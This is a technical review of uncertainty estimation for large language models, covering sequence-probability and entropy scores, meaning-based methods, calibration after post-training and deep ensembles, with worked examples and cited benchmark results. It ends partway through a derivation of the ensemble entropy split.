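# Deep Ensembles and Semantic-Embedding Methods for Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models

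## What an uncertainty estimate for a language model measures

Uncertainty estimation for large language models is the attempt to score how far a user can rely on a model's answer. A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Such models write fluently whether or not the content is true, so a false answer often looks no different from a true one. A useful estimate would assign higher uncertainty to false answers, and a program could then withhold them or pass them to a person. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest arrangement, which is to compute a confidence score for the answer and output "I do not know" if the score is below a threshold.

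Researchers estimate a language model's uncertainty in several ways. They can read the probabilities that the model gives to the words it writes. They can train several networks separately, which together form a deep ensemble, and compare their predictions. They can also draw several answers from one model and measure how far the answers differ in meaning, often after turning each answer into a vector. These methods measure different things, so a comparison has to start from what each one measures.

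### Probability over whole answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. A decoding procedure picks one token, appends it, and the computation runs again until the procedure picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is therefore a product:

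$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The sequence probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. If a model gives "In" a probability of 0.25 as the first token, "1889" a probability of 0.8 after "In", and the end token a probability of 1 after "1889", the answer "In 1889" has a sequence probability of 0.25 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. Every possible answer has a sequence probability, so the model defines a distribution over whole answers. Researchers mostly study this distribution by sampling from it, because there are too many possible answers to list.

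Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, while sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. The temperature $T$ adjusts these probabilities by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. If the candidates for the next token are "1889", "1887" and "1891" with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold.

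A single invented example illustrates all the estimators. A model is asked "When was the Eiffel Tower completed?" and returns five equally likely samples: "1889", "It was finished in 1889", "In 1889", "1887" and "1891". Three of them give the right year, each in different words.

The usual measure of spread in a distribution is its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

which is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Taken as strings, the five answers have an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61 nats. For the three next-token probabilities above, the entropy is 0.60 nats at temperature 0.5, 0.95 at temperature 1 and 1.06 at temperature 2, although the model and its training are the same in all three cases. An entropy estimated from samples thus belongs to a decoding setting. Ou, Liang and colleagues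 (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, accordingly list decoding as a source of uncertainty in its own right, next to the input, the model's parameters and the token distribution.

The 1.61 nats also overstate the disagreement, because three of the five strings mean the same thing. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this as a basic difference from ordinary classification, because many wordings can express the same meaning and a token probability mixes the choice of wording with uncertainty about the content.

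Entailment models and sentence embeddings are two tools for comparing meanings. An entailment model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If each sentence follows from the other, they count as equivalent. A sentence embedding is a vector produced by a network that places texts with similar meanings close together. Embeddings are usually compared by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives "10 cents" and "$0.10" as an example of two answers with different forms but the same content. An entailment model classifies the relation between such answers, while embeddings give a degree of similarity. Both tools rely on separate models that can make errors.

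### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Entropy gives a single number for uncertainty that can have different sources. Aleatoric uncertainty remains because the question or the data allow several outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who doesn't know Swahili may well put 50% on each answer in both cases, but a dictionary can settle only the question about the word.

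The coin example applies directly to language models. No extra context or training data would let a model predict a fair flip with better than 50% accuracy, as the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) adds examples from language itself. A phrase with more than one valid reading creates aleatoric uncertainty, while a model trained mainly on English has epistemic uncertainty about a language with few texts. Uncertainty about the Eiffel Tower's date is also epistemic, because the date is on record.

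The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the examples suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes of data points that overlap when only one feature is recorded. More data with only that feature would not separate them, so the uncertainty in the overlap is aleatoric. Recording a second feature separates the classes. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that this also spreads the same data more thinly over a larger space, so epistemic uncertainty rises as aleatoric uncertainty falls. The division therefore holds only for a fixed set of inputs and a fixed class of models. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) similarly notes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge.

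Researchers disagree about what to hold fixed when they separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in language models. Xia and colleagues class vague prompts as aleatoric. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) classes unclear goals in a prompt as epistemic and decoding as aleatoric. Either choice is defensible, because a prompt's vagueness is irreducible if the prompt must stand as written, but a further question may remove it if the system can ask the user what was meant. Readers can therefore interpret the claim that a method "measures epistemic uncertainty" only if they know what the experiment held fixed.

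### Spread, correctness and doubt about the model

Papers on the subject use the word uncertainty for at least three quantities.

An uncertainty estimate can measure the spread of a model's outputs. This spread depends on the question and the model, but not on the right answer. Liang and colleagues define uncertainty this way, as the dispersion of the model's predictive state, and stress that there is no ground truth to check it against.

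An uncertainty estimate can also measure the probability that a particular answer is right. Liang and colleagues use the word "confidence" only for the model's belief about whether an answer is right. Kang and colleagues similarly distinguish scores for a question alone from scores for a question together with one answer. In the Eiffel Tower example, the spread is the same whichever answer the system outputs. But a score based on agreement would be 0.6 for 1889, which three of the five samples support, and 0.2 for 1887, which only one supports.

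There is also doubt about which model to trust. A model from a second training run, or from another developer, might have put most of its probability on 1887. The five samples contain no information about how other models would answer, because they all come from one set of weights.

Spread is higher on average when a model's answer is wrong. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v3.2 on 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Entropy averaged 0.844 nats when the model was right and 1.567 nats when it was wrong, while the probability of the chosen option averaged 0.554 when it was right and 0.249 when it was wrong. But models also make confident errors, which are wrong answers that they repeat consistently or give high probability. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which produce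 a text by cleaning up a noisy or masked version of it in repeated steps. It found 78 cases where the outputs were highly concentrated on a wrong answer, making up 4.9% of the sample and 13.4% of all wrong answers. In 98.7% of those cases all 20 runs agreed, so a measure of disagreement between runs could not have flagged them. The frequency of confident errors will vary with the model and the questions, and the 4.9% figure comes from diffusion models rather than models that write token by token.

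Uncertainty about the model can help identify wrong answers when a model's own answers vary little. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) pooled several datasets and sorted the questions by how much a model's own answers varied. When they varied little, wrong answers showed more disagreement with other models than right ones did, and this difference shrank as the variation grew. The two signals are therefore partly complementary, but adding them without first checking which is informative for a given question could lose the benefit of having both.

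### What can vary, and what access allows

Some uncertainty estimates use the probabilities from a single run. Others vary some part of the setup and measure how much the answer changes, so they cannot show the effect of anything held fixed.

Repeated sampling, with the question and weights fixed, shows how much one model's answers vary. Training several networks, or several small sets of added weights for the same network, shows how much the answer depends on a particular training run. Comparing different models also captures differences in design and training data, but models trained on similar texts may make the same mistakes. Some methods also reword the question and check whether the answer changes.

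Which methods a researcher can use depends on their access to the model. Many commercial services return only text, which is enough to sample repeatedly, compare answers by meaning, put the question to other models and ask a model to state its confidence. Ou and colleagues consider these black-box methods the easiest to deploy but usually less fine-grained, because they infer uncertainty indirectly from finished answers.

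Token probabilities let one compute the sequence probability of an answer, or use it to weight each sample instead of counting all samples equally. Xia and colleagues distinguish methods that need only the probabilities of the answer's tokens from methods that need the full distribution over the vocabulary at every step. The difference matters when a service reveals only part of that distribution.

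Access to the weights lets researchers inspect the model's internal states and train it further, including training an ensemble, but it does not directly give them the epistemic uncertainty. The standard decomposition splits total entropy into an average entropy and a term for disagreement. The disagreement term is the epistemic part, and it equals the mutual information between the output and the model's parameters. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) states that this quantity has no tractable estimator for models of this scale. In practice, researchers replace the full range of plausible weights with a few networks or a mathematical approximation, and the quality of the estimate depends on how well the replacement represents that range.

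### Ranking, selective prediction and calibration

To test an estimator, researchers collect answers, label each one right or wrong, and compare the labels with the estimator's scores. They disagree about the rules for labeling. The table gives answers to six different questions, with two invented uncertainty scores for each. One minus the score serves as the predicted probability that the answer is right.

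| Answer | Label | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 2 | right | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| 4 | right | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.06 | 0.9 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Three wrong and three right answers make nine pairs. Score A orders all of them correctly except the pair of answers 3 and 4, so its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and a random one 0.5.

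Selective prediction means answering only when the uncertainty is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.025 on Score A, the system answers two of the six questions and makes no errors. At 0.045 it answers four and gets one wrong, an error rate of 25%. If it answers all six, the error rate is 50%. The estimator determines which combinations of questions answered and error rate are possible, and the threshold selects one of them.

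*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined whether the hedges that models add without being asked indicate which answers are wrong. Hedging was a weak signal of error, with an AUROC of 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a system that discarded every hedged answer would still be wrong on about two in five of the answers it kept.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Score A is poorly calibrated because its stated probabilities average 0.965, while half of the answers are right. Score B ranks the answers in the same order, so it has the same AUROC and supports the same selective predictions once the threshold is adjusted to its scale. But its stated probabilities average 0.5, which matches the share of right answers (six answers are too few for a finer check). Liang and colleagues point out the opposite failure,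 in which a constant score equal to the overall accuracy has no calibration error but cannot rank answers.

In practice, estimators that rank answers well are not always the better calibrated ones. Ou and colleagues tested 16 estimators on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with the small model Qwen3-1.7B. They measured expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the share of correct answers in each bin. Perplexity, a score computed from the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, had one of the better AUROCs, 0.71, but one of the worst calibration errors, 0.74. Perplexity is not a probability, so its calibration error depends partly on how it is converted to one. The estimator with the smallest calibration error, 0.41, ranked answers worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.37. Good ranking is enough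 for deciding which answers to check first, but a user who weighs the chance of an error against its consequences needs the probability itself to be accurate.

AUROC also gives an idea of how much deeper access to a model improves uncertainty estimates. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers on labelled answers to predict correctness, giving them progressively more information about the model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, features of the meanings of the greedy answer and 20 sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.871. Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.884, and adding the network's internal states raised it to 0.908. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the same steps gave 0.922, 0.929 and 0.965. These gains are modest, and they come from one family of classifiers and from models of seven or eight billion parameters. The estimators in common use, most of which don't learn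 from labelled answers, captured less of the available information about correctness than the classifiers did.

Most published results concern ranking. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 test uncertainty scores against correctness, and 81 of those report only ranking metrics.

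## Measures built from token probabilities

A program with access to a model's token probabilities can score an answer without training a further model, and often without generating any other text. The simplest score is the negative logarithm of the sequence probability (NLL), which turns the product of token probabilities into a sum:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(y) = -\ln p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

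The NLL is zero if every token had probability 1, and each doubtful token adds to it. Dividing by the number of tokens $T$ gives the length-normalised NLL, and perplexity is the exponential of that average:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(\frac{\mathrm{NLL}(y)}{T}\right)$$

Perplexity and the length-normalised NLL rank answers identically. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) lists perplexity and the NLL of the most likely answer among the measures that need only one output sequence.

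Both scores use only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Token entropy uses the model's whole distribution over the vocabulary $V$ at one step, and mean token entropy averages it over the answer:

$$h_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v) \ln p_t(v), \qquad \bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

Suppose a model samples the answer "It was finished in 1889" with the invented token probabilities below, and that at each step one other token has all the remaining probability.

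| Token | Probability | −ln p | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| was | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| finished | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| in | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 1889 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

Without the end token, the sequence probability is 0.13 and the NLL is 2.04. The length-normalised NLL is 0.41, the perplexity is 1.50 and the mean token entropy is 0.50. Only the year token answers the question, and it contributes 11% of the NLL. The word "finished" contributes 45%, because the model could also have written "completed".

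Predictive entropy is the entropy of the distribution over all possible answers as strings. Researchers estimate it by drawing $N$ answers from the model and averaging their NLLs:

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \ln p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} -\ln p(y^{(n)} \mid x)$$

An entropy estimate from a few samples can be rough. If one answer has probability 0.9 and a hundred others have 0.001 each, the true entropy is 0.79 nats. Ten samples give an estimate of 0.11 if all of them are the common answer, which happens about a third of the time, and 1.47 if two of them are rare answers. The formula also requires samples from the model's own distribution, so samples drawn at another temperature need reweighting.

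### Long answers and short errors

Sequence probability falls as an answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.59 and a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.53, while a 50-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.005 and an NLL of 5.27. Measured by NLL, the longer answer is far more uncertain, even though every token in both answers has the same probability.

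Length normalisation removes this difference, since both answers then score 0.105. But it makes longer answers look more certain when the doubt is confined to one token. If the year has a probability of 0.1 and every other token 0.99, the length-normalised NLL is 0.47 in a five-token answer and 0.06 in a 50-token answer, because the longer answer averages the year with more high-probability tokens.

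The mean token entropy can also be the same whether uncertainty is spread evenly over an answer or concentrated on one token. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the mean with the maximum. They collect token entropies from answers known to be correct, convert the mean and maximum of a new answer into percentiles of that collection, and take the geometric mean of the two. In a synthetic test where true and false answers had the same mean entropy, the shape of the entropy distribution still helped to separate them. Their error guarantees assume that the token entropies in a correct answer are independent draws from one distribution, which they acknowledge is not strictly true.

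Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, look for the weakest point of an answer. Their method joins token pieces into words and averages the token probabilities within each word to get a confidence $q_k$. It then averages every pair of neighbouring words and keeps the lowest pair:

$$R = -\ln \min_{k} \frac{q_k + q_{k+1}}{2}$$

If a year with probability 0.1 appears next to a word with probability 0.99, the pair average is 0.545 and the score is 0.61, whether the answer has five words or 50. Qiao and colleagues use pairs because a single rare but correct name can have a low probability. The method assumes that factual errors coincide with a local drop in confidence, so it misses a false date that the model generates with high probability.

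Qiao and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. When they labelled answers by word overlap with a reference, their score had an average AUROC 0.148 higher than perplexity and 0.039 higher than the lowest single token probability. More than half of the gain over perplexity came from four of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, in which perplexity ranked answers worse than chance. They normalised all the ordinary likelihood scores by length, so the comparison doesn't show how their score would do against the unnormalised NLL.

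Finding the weakest span worked less well on longer texts with human labels. On 899 responses from RAGTruth, which covers question answering, summaries and descriptions of data, its AUROC was 0.587, compared with 0.473 for perplexity. On FELM's open-ended responses, its AUROC was 0.596, below the 0.632 for mean token entropy, which used the full next-token distribution. The method avoids dilution, but it separated true responses from false ones only slightly better than chance in these texts.

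### One meaning in many wordings

The main objection to string probabilities would hold even if every answer had the same length:

1. A model assigns probability to strings, and each string is one particular wording.
2. Several wordings can express the same answer, so the model splits that answer's probability among them.
3. Predictive entropy counts this split as spread.
4. A user who wants to know whether the answer is right does not care which wording the model picks.

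Predictive entropy therefore overstates the doubt about the answer. In the Eiffel Tower example, the entropy of 1.61 nats over strings falls to 0.95 nats over meanings, whose probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The other 0.66 nats come from the choice among three wordings of 1889. In general,

$$H(\text{strings}) = H(\text{meanings}) + \sum_{m} p(m)\, H(\text{strings} \mid m)$$

The last term is the average uncertainty about the wording once the meaning is fixed. It varies between questions, since an answer that takes a full sentence can be worded in more ways than an answer that is just a year. The objection therefore matters for ranking. If the term were the same for every question, it would raise all the scores equally and leave the AUROC unchanged.

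Length normalisation doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose each word is one token, the first token of each answer has probability 0.2, and all later tokens are certain. "1889" and "It was finished in 1889" then both have a sequence probability of 0.2, but their perplexities are 5 and 1.38.

A possible repair is to give more weight to the words that carry the answer. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, use the example "density of an object", given in reply to a question about the ratio of mass to volume, where "density" carries almost all the meaning. Their method, SAR, deletes one token at a time and measures how similar the text remains, using a separate similarity model $g$ with values from 0 to 1. The relevance of token $i$ is

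$$R_i = 1 - |g(\text{text}, \text{text without token } i)|$$

The method divides each token's relevance by the sum of the relevances of all tokens in the answer to get a weight $\tilde{R}_i$. The token-level score is the weighted sum of the tokens' negative log-probabilities, $-\sum_i \tilde{R}_i \ln p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$.

If "1889" has a weight of 0.8 in the answer from the table and the other four words have 0.05 each, the weighted score is 0.27, and the year contributes two-thirds of it. If the year's probability then drops from 0.8 to 0.1, the weighted score rises sevenfold to 1.93, while the unweighted average only doubles, from 0.41 to 0.82.

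Duan and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from OPT-13B on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. Most tokens had low relevance, but together they accounted for most of the uncertainty. Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) also has a sentence-level part, which adds a share of similar answers' probability to each sampled answer's probability. For example, "1889" and "In 1889" each raise the other's score.

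In tests on four instruction-tuned models from 2023 and two datasets, most of the improvement came from the sentence-level part, which shares probability between similar answers. Predictive entropy had an average AUROC of 0.675. Weighting tokens by relevance raised this only to 0.678, while sentence-level sharing alone raised it to 0.727 and both together to 0.724. Sentence-level sharing requires several samples, but with only two it took 2.64 seconds per question, half the time of predictive entropy with five, and still ranked answers better.

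Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, avoid the extra samples by pooling probability within a single answer. Before any question arrives, they sort the model's vocabulary into clusters of tokens with similar embeddings. At each step of the answer, they add up the probabilities of all tokens in the same cluster as the chosen one, such as "TV" and "television". They also include tokens that match the beginning of the remaining text, because a model can write "television" as one token or as "tele" and "vision". If $\mathcal{T}_i$ is the resulting set at step $i$, the uncertainty is

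$$S = 1 - \prod_{i} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{T}_i} p(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Suppose the alternative to "finished" in the table's answer was "completed", with the remaining 0.6 probability. Pooling the two words' probabilities raises the value for that step from 0.4 to 1 and the product for the whole answer from 0.13 to 0.32, so the uncertainty falls from 0.87 to 0.68.

The method assumes that tokens with nearby embeddings are interchangeable in the answer. Since the embeddings ignore context, a word with two meanings can end up in the wrong cluster, although Cao and colleagues expect the model to give little probability to words that don't fit. A cluster containing both "1889" and "1887" would do more harm, because it would hide the model's uncertainty about the year from the user. Pooling also works on one token position at a time, so it can't match "In 1889" with "It was finished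 in 1889", whose first tokens are not synonyms.

Cao and colleagues compared pooled with plain sequence probability on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, pooling raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06, such as from 0.770 to 0.827 for Qwen2.5-7B. On TriviaQA, where the AUROC was already higher, the gain was only 0.01 to 0.02. Splitting probability among synonyms thus lowers accuracy somewhat, and pooling recovers part of the loss with little added computation. On average, it added 98% less computing time than a similar method that runs an entailment model on the alternatives to each token.

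### The case for the most likely answer

Sequence probability also has a theoretical defence. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) argue that the NLL of the single most likely answer is as principled a measure as predictive entropy. They start from proper scoring rules, which score a probabilistic prediction against the actual outcome and give the best expected score to a predictor that reports the true distribution.

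In this argument, total uncertainty is the expected score, treated as a loss, when the given model produces the answers and each plausible setting of the model's parameters is treated in turn as the true model. It is the sum of an entropy term for the given model and a term for the divergence between that model and the alternatives. The divergence term is the epistemic part. Aichberger and colleagues drop it because they consider it too hard to estimate, and work on predictive entropy also leaves it out.

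The remaining term depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score it is the predictive entropy. The zero-one score gives a loss of 0 if a sampled answer is the most likely one and 1 otherwise, and the remaining term becomes

$$1 - p(y^* \mid x), \qquad y^* = \arg\max_{y} p(y \mid x)$$

Replacing this with $-\ln p(y^* \mid x)$ doesn't change the ranking of questions. Finding $y^*$ exactly would mean searching all possible strings, so Aichberger and colleagues use the greedy-decoded answer and call the result G-NLL.

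The derivation justifies the score only if one accepts the zero-one rule over strings, which counts a paraphrase of the most likely answer as wrong. In the Eiffel Tower example, this rule gives an uncertainty of 0.8, while the same rule applied to meanings would give 0.4. Aichberger and colleagues point out this semantic version, but it needs several samples and so loses the computational advantage.

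Greedy decoding can also miss the most likely string. Suppose the first token is "It" with probability 0.5 or "In" with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding picks "It", and if the best continuation has probability 0.4, the full answer has probability 0.2. If "1889" follows "In" with probability 0.9, "In 1889" is more likely, at 0.36. On TriviaQA, beam search, which tracks several partial answers at once, gave a slightly higher AUROC than greedy decoding. Using a single randomly sampled answer gave a clearly lower AUROC than either.

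Aichberger and colleagues argue on practical grounds that the most likely answer is easier to estimate than an entropy. Suppose the answers whose log-probability is within a chosen margin of the best one have a combined probability of 30%. Their bound then guarantees that ten random samples include at least one of these answers with 95% probability. For entropy, if log-probabilities range over 20 nats, their bound requires about 740 samples to guarantee an error below one nat with the same probability. These are worst-case guarantees, so fewer samples may be enough. But in a simulation small enough to compute the true values, entropy estimates varied widely with few samples, while greedy decoding was usually accurate.

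Aichberger and colleagues tested six models on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SVAMP, a set of elementary mathematics problems. G-NLL used one greedy answer, while each of the other measures used ten samples. Averaged over all settings, G-NLL had an AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.677 for predictive entropy and 0.689 for its length-normalised form. The best sampling-based measure was a version of semantic entropy, the entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning, at 0.707.

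G-NLL was best in 13 of 18 settings. Three of its five losses came on the largest instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.1-70B, by margins of 0.007 to 0.038. It was much weaker on full sentences, with AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.65. For the four Llama models, predictive entropy fell from 0.68–0.70 on short phrases to 0.55–0.56 on sentences under the same automatic judge. Semantic entropy fell by a similar amount, so variation in wording cannot fully explain the drop.

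Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, argue that one answer is too few when several are plausible. Their method, PRO, ranks the generated answers by probability, $p_1 \geq p_2 \geq \dots$, and uses the top $K$:

$$\mathrm{PRO} = -\ln p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{p_K}$$

The formula follows from treating every answer outside the top $K$ as if it had probability $p_K$. These answers have at most that probability, so their true contribution to the entropy is at least as large, and PRO is a lower bound on predictive entropy. If the answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, PRO is 0.51 for $K=1$, 0.95 for $K=2$ and 1.09 for $K=3$, which equals the full entropy. With $K=1$, PRO reduces to the NLL of the most likely answer. The bound can fail if the search misses one of the $K$ most likely answers.

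PRO chooses $K$ separately for each question by keeping the answers whose probability exceeds a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues tuned the threshold for each model and dataset on about 100 validation questions, and the chosen values ranged from 0.05 to 0.90. PRO's reported results therefore depend on labelled examples, although the method needs no model training. Where no labelled examples are available, Nguyen and colleagues suggest a default threshold of 0.4.

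PRO had an average AUROC of 0.739 across five models and three datasets, compared with 0.715 for the single-answer NLL. The benefit of using a second and third answer depended heavily on the model. Two-thirds of the total gain came from Llama2-13B on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. On TriviaQA, PRO raised the AUROC for Llama2-13B from 0.684 to 0.802. For the two Falcon models, the improvement was between zero and 0.007.

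Predictive entropy reached only 0.600 in the same test, but the baseline may have been weak. Nguyen and colleagues computed it by summing $-p \ln p$ over the ten generated answers. If each answer has a probability of 0.01, the sum is only 0.46, although the average NLL is 4.6. A model that spreads its probability over many strings can therefore look certain. PRO also does not resolve the objection about wording. With five strings at 0.2 each, it gives 1.61 nats for every $K$.

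### Access and calibration after post-training

All these scores require token probabilities. Mean token entropy needs the full distribution over the vocabulary, and pooling by embedding needs the model's token embeddings as well, which closed commercial models usually do not provide.

The scores also assume that the probabilities still reflect how likely the model is to be right. Developers post-train base models to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer, which changes the probabilities for reasons other than accuracy.

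*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests three versions of Mistral-7B to see whether the probability each gives to an answer's meaning matches how often that answer is right. The base model and a version trained further on example answers were better calibrated than the third version. The third, which was also trained with direct preference optimisation on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated. The paper attributes this to the training loss, because predicting text rewards a model for matching the true frequencies and preference optimisation does not.

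Base models can also be poorly calibrated. In the same study, they were calibrated when they answered mathematics questions immediately but systematically underconfident when they reasoned step by step first. Users of reasoning models can't assume that good calibration on short answers carries over to answers reached by reasoning.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports a similar contrast between Llama 2 and its chat version, which was trained with human feedback. Averaging over paraphrases of a question improved the base model's calibration only slightly, which suggests that its probabilities for a single phrasing were already well calibrated. The chat model's answers depended more on how the question was phrased.

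The chat format may also contribute to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so they could not separate its effect from that of instruction tuning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that these models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. It also attributes the problem to benchmarks that score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

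A poorly calibrated score can still rank answers well, as Score A in the earlier table shows. Aichberger and colleagues report results consistent with this. On short answers labelled by word overlap, G-NLL had an AUROC of 0.824 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.838 for the instruction-tuned version. For the 70B model, the AUROC was lower after instruction tuning, at 0.792 compared with 0.820. A threshold on G-NLL can therefore still select answers for checking after post-training, but G-NLL needs recalibration on labelled answers before its value can be read as a probability of error.

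## Deep ensembles: disagreement between separately trained models

Token probabilities come from one network, so they cannot show how much its predictions would change if a developer trained it again from a different start. A deep ensemble makes this comparison possible. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a recipe that changes ordinary training very little:

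1. Choose a network that outputs a probability for every possible answer, and train it with a proper scoring rule such as the logarithmic loss.
2. Give $M$ copies of the network different random starting weights. The recommended default is $M = 5$.
3. Train each copy separately on all the data, shuffled in a different order.
4. Average the copies' predictions $p_m$ with equal weights:

$$\bar{p}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y)$$

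As an optional step, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained each network on inputs altered slightly to raise its loss. This helped on some datasets, but on one of them the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. They also tried bagging, a standard way to make ensembles diverse by training each member on its own random resample of the data. Bagging made the results worse, perhaps because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

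A single network misclassified 22.2% of the images in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. An ensemble of five misclassified 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten misclassified 18.7%. The average negative log-likelihood of the correct label fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten. Five networks gave about 88% of the improvement from ten, with half the training computation.

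### Different starts and the Bayesian reading

Many different settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well, and the initial weights affect which one training reaches. But different weights don't guarantee different predictions, since reordering a network's hidden units changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes.

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained image classifiers from different random initializations, then compared their weights and counted how often two networks chose different labels. The weight vectors of two such networks were almost orthogonal, and their predictions differed much more than those of checkpoints saved during a single training run.

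They also made variants of one trained network by adding random noise to its weights or by dropout, which switches off random units. The variants' predictions stayed close to the original's, even when their weights were far from the original's. At a given accuracy, networks trained from separate random starts differed more in their predictions than these variants did, and the gap was wider on harder datasets and with stronger networks. Separately fine-tuned copies of one pretrained language model may differ less than networks trained from random weights, because the copies share most of their training.

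Bayesian statistics gives a possible interpretation of the ensemble. It starts from a prior distribution over the weights $\theta$ and updates it with the data $D$:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{n} p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta)$$

A Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all possible weights, each counted in proportion to its probability given the training data (the posterior). Ordinary training with a suitable penalty on the weights finds one peak of the posterior. An ensemble finds several peaks, so its average can approximate the Bayesian one. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* credits Wilson and Izmailov with this argument, and Wild and colleagues with a more rigorous link between ensembles and Bayesian inference. Pearce and colleagues changed the training method to pull each member's weights towards a separate random draw from the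 prior, which makes the ensemble approximate the posterior.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call their method non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the network's parameters is true, and more data shifts the average towards the single best setting. An ensemble counts all its members equally, which can help if no single network can represent the truth. However, a member from a narrow peak of the posterior then counts as much as one from a broad peak with far more posterior probability. The review concludes that the standard recipe still lacks the formal justification of traditional Bayesian methods.

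### Splitting the entropy of the average

The entropy of the average prediction splits exactly into an average member entropy and a disagreement term. Substituting the definition of $\bar{p}$ outside the logarithm gives

$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_y \bar{p}(y) \ln \bar{p}(y) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_y p_m(y) \ln \bar{p}(y)$$

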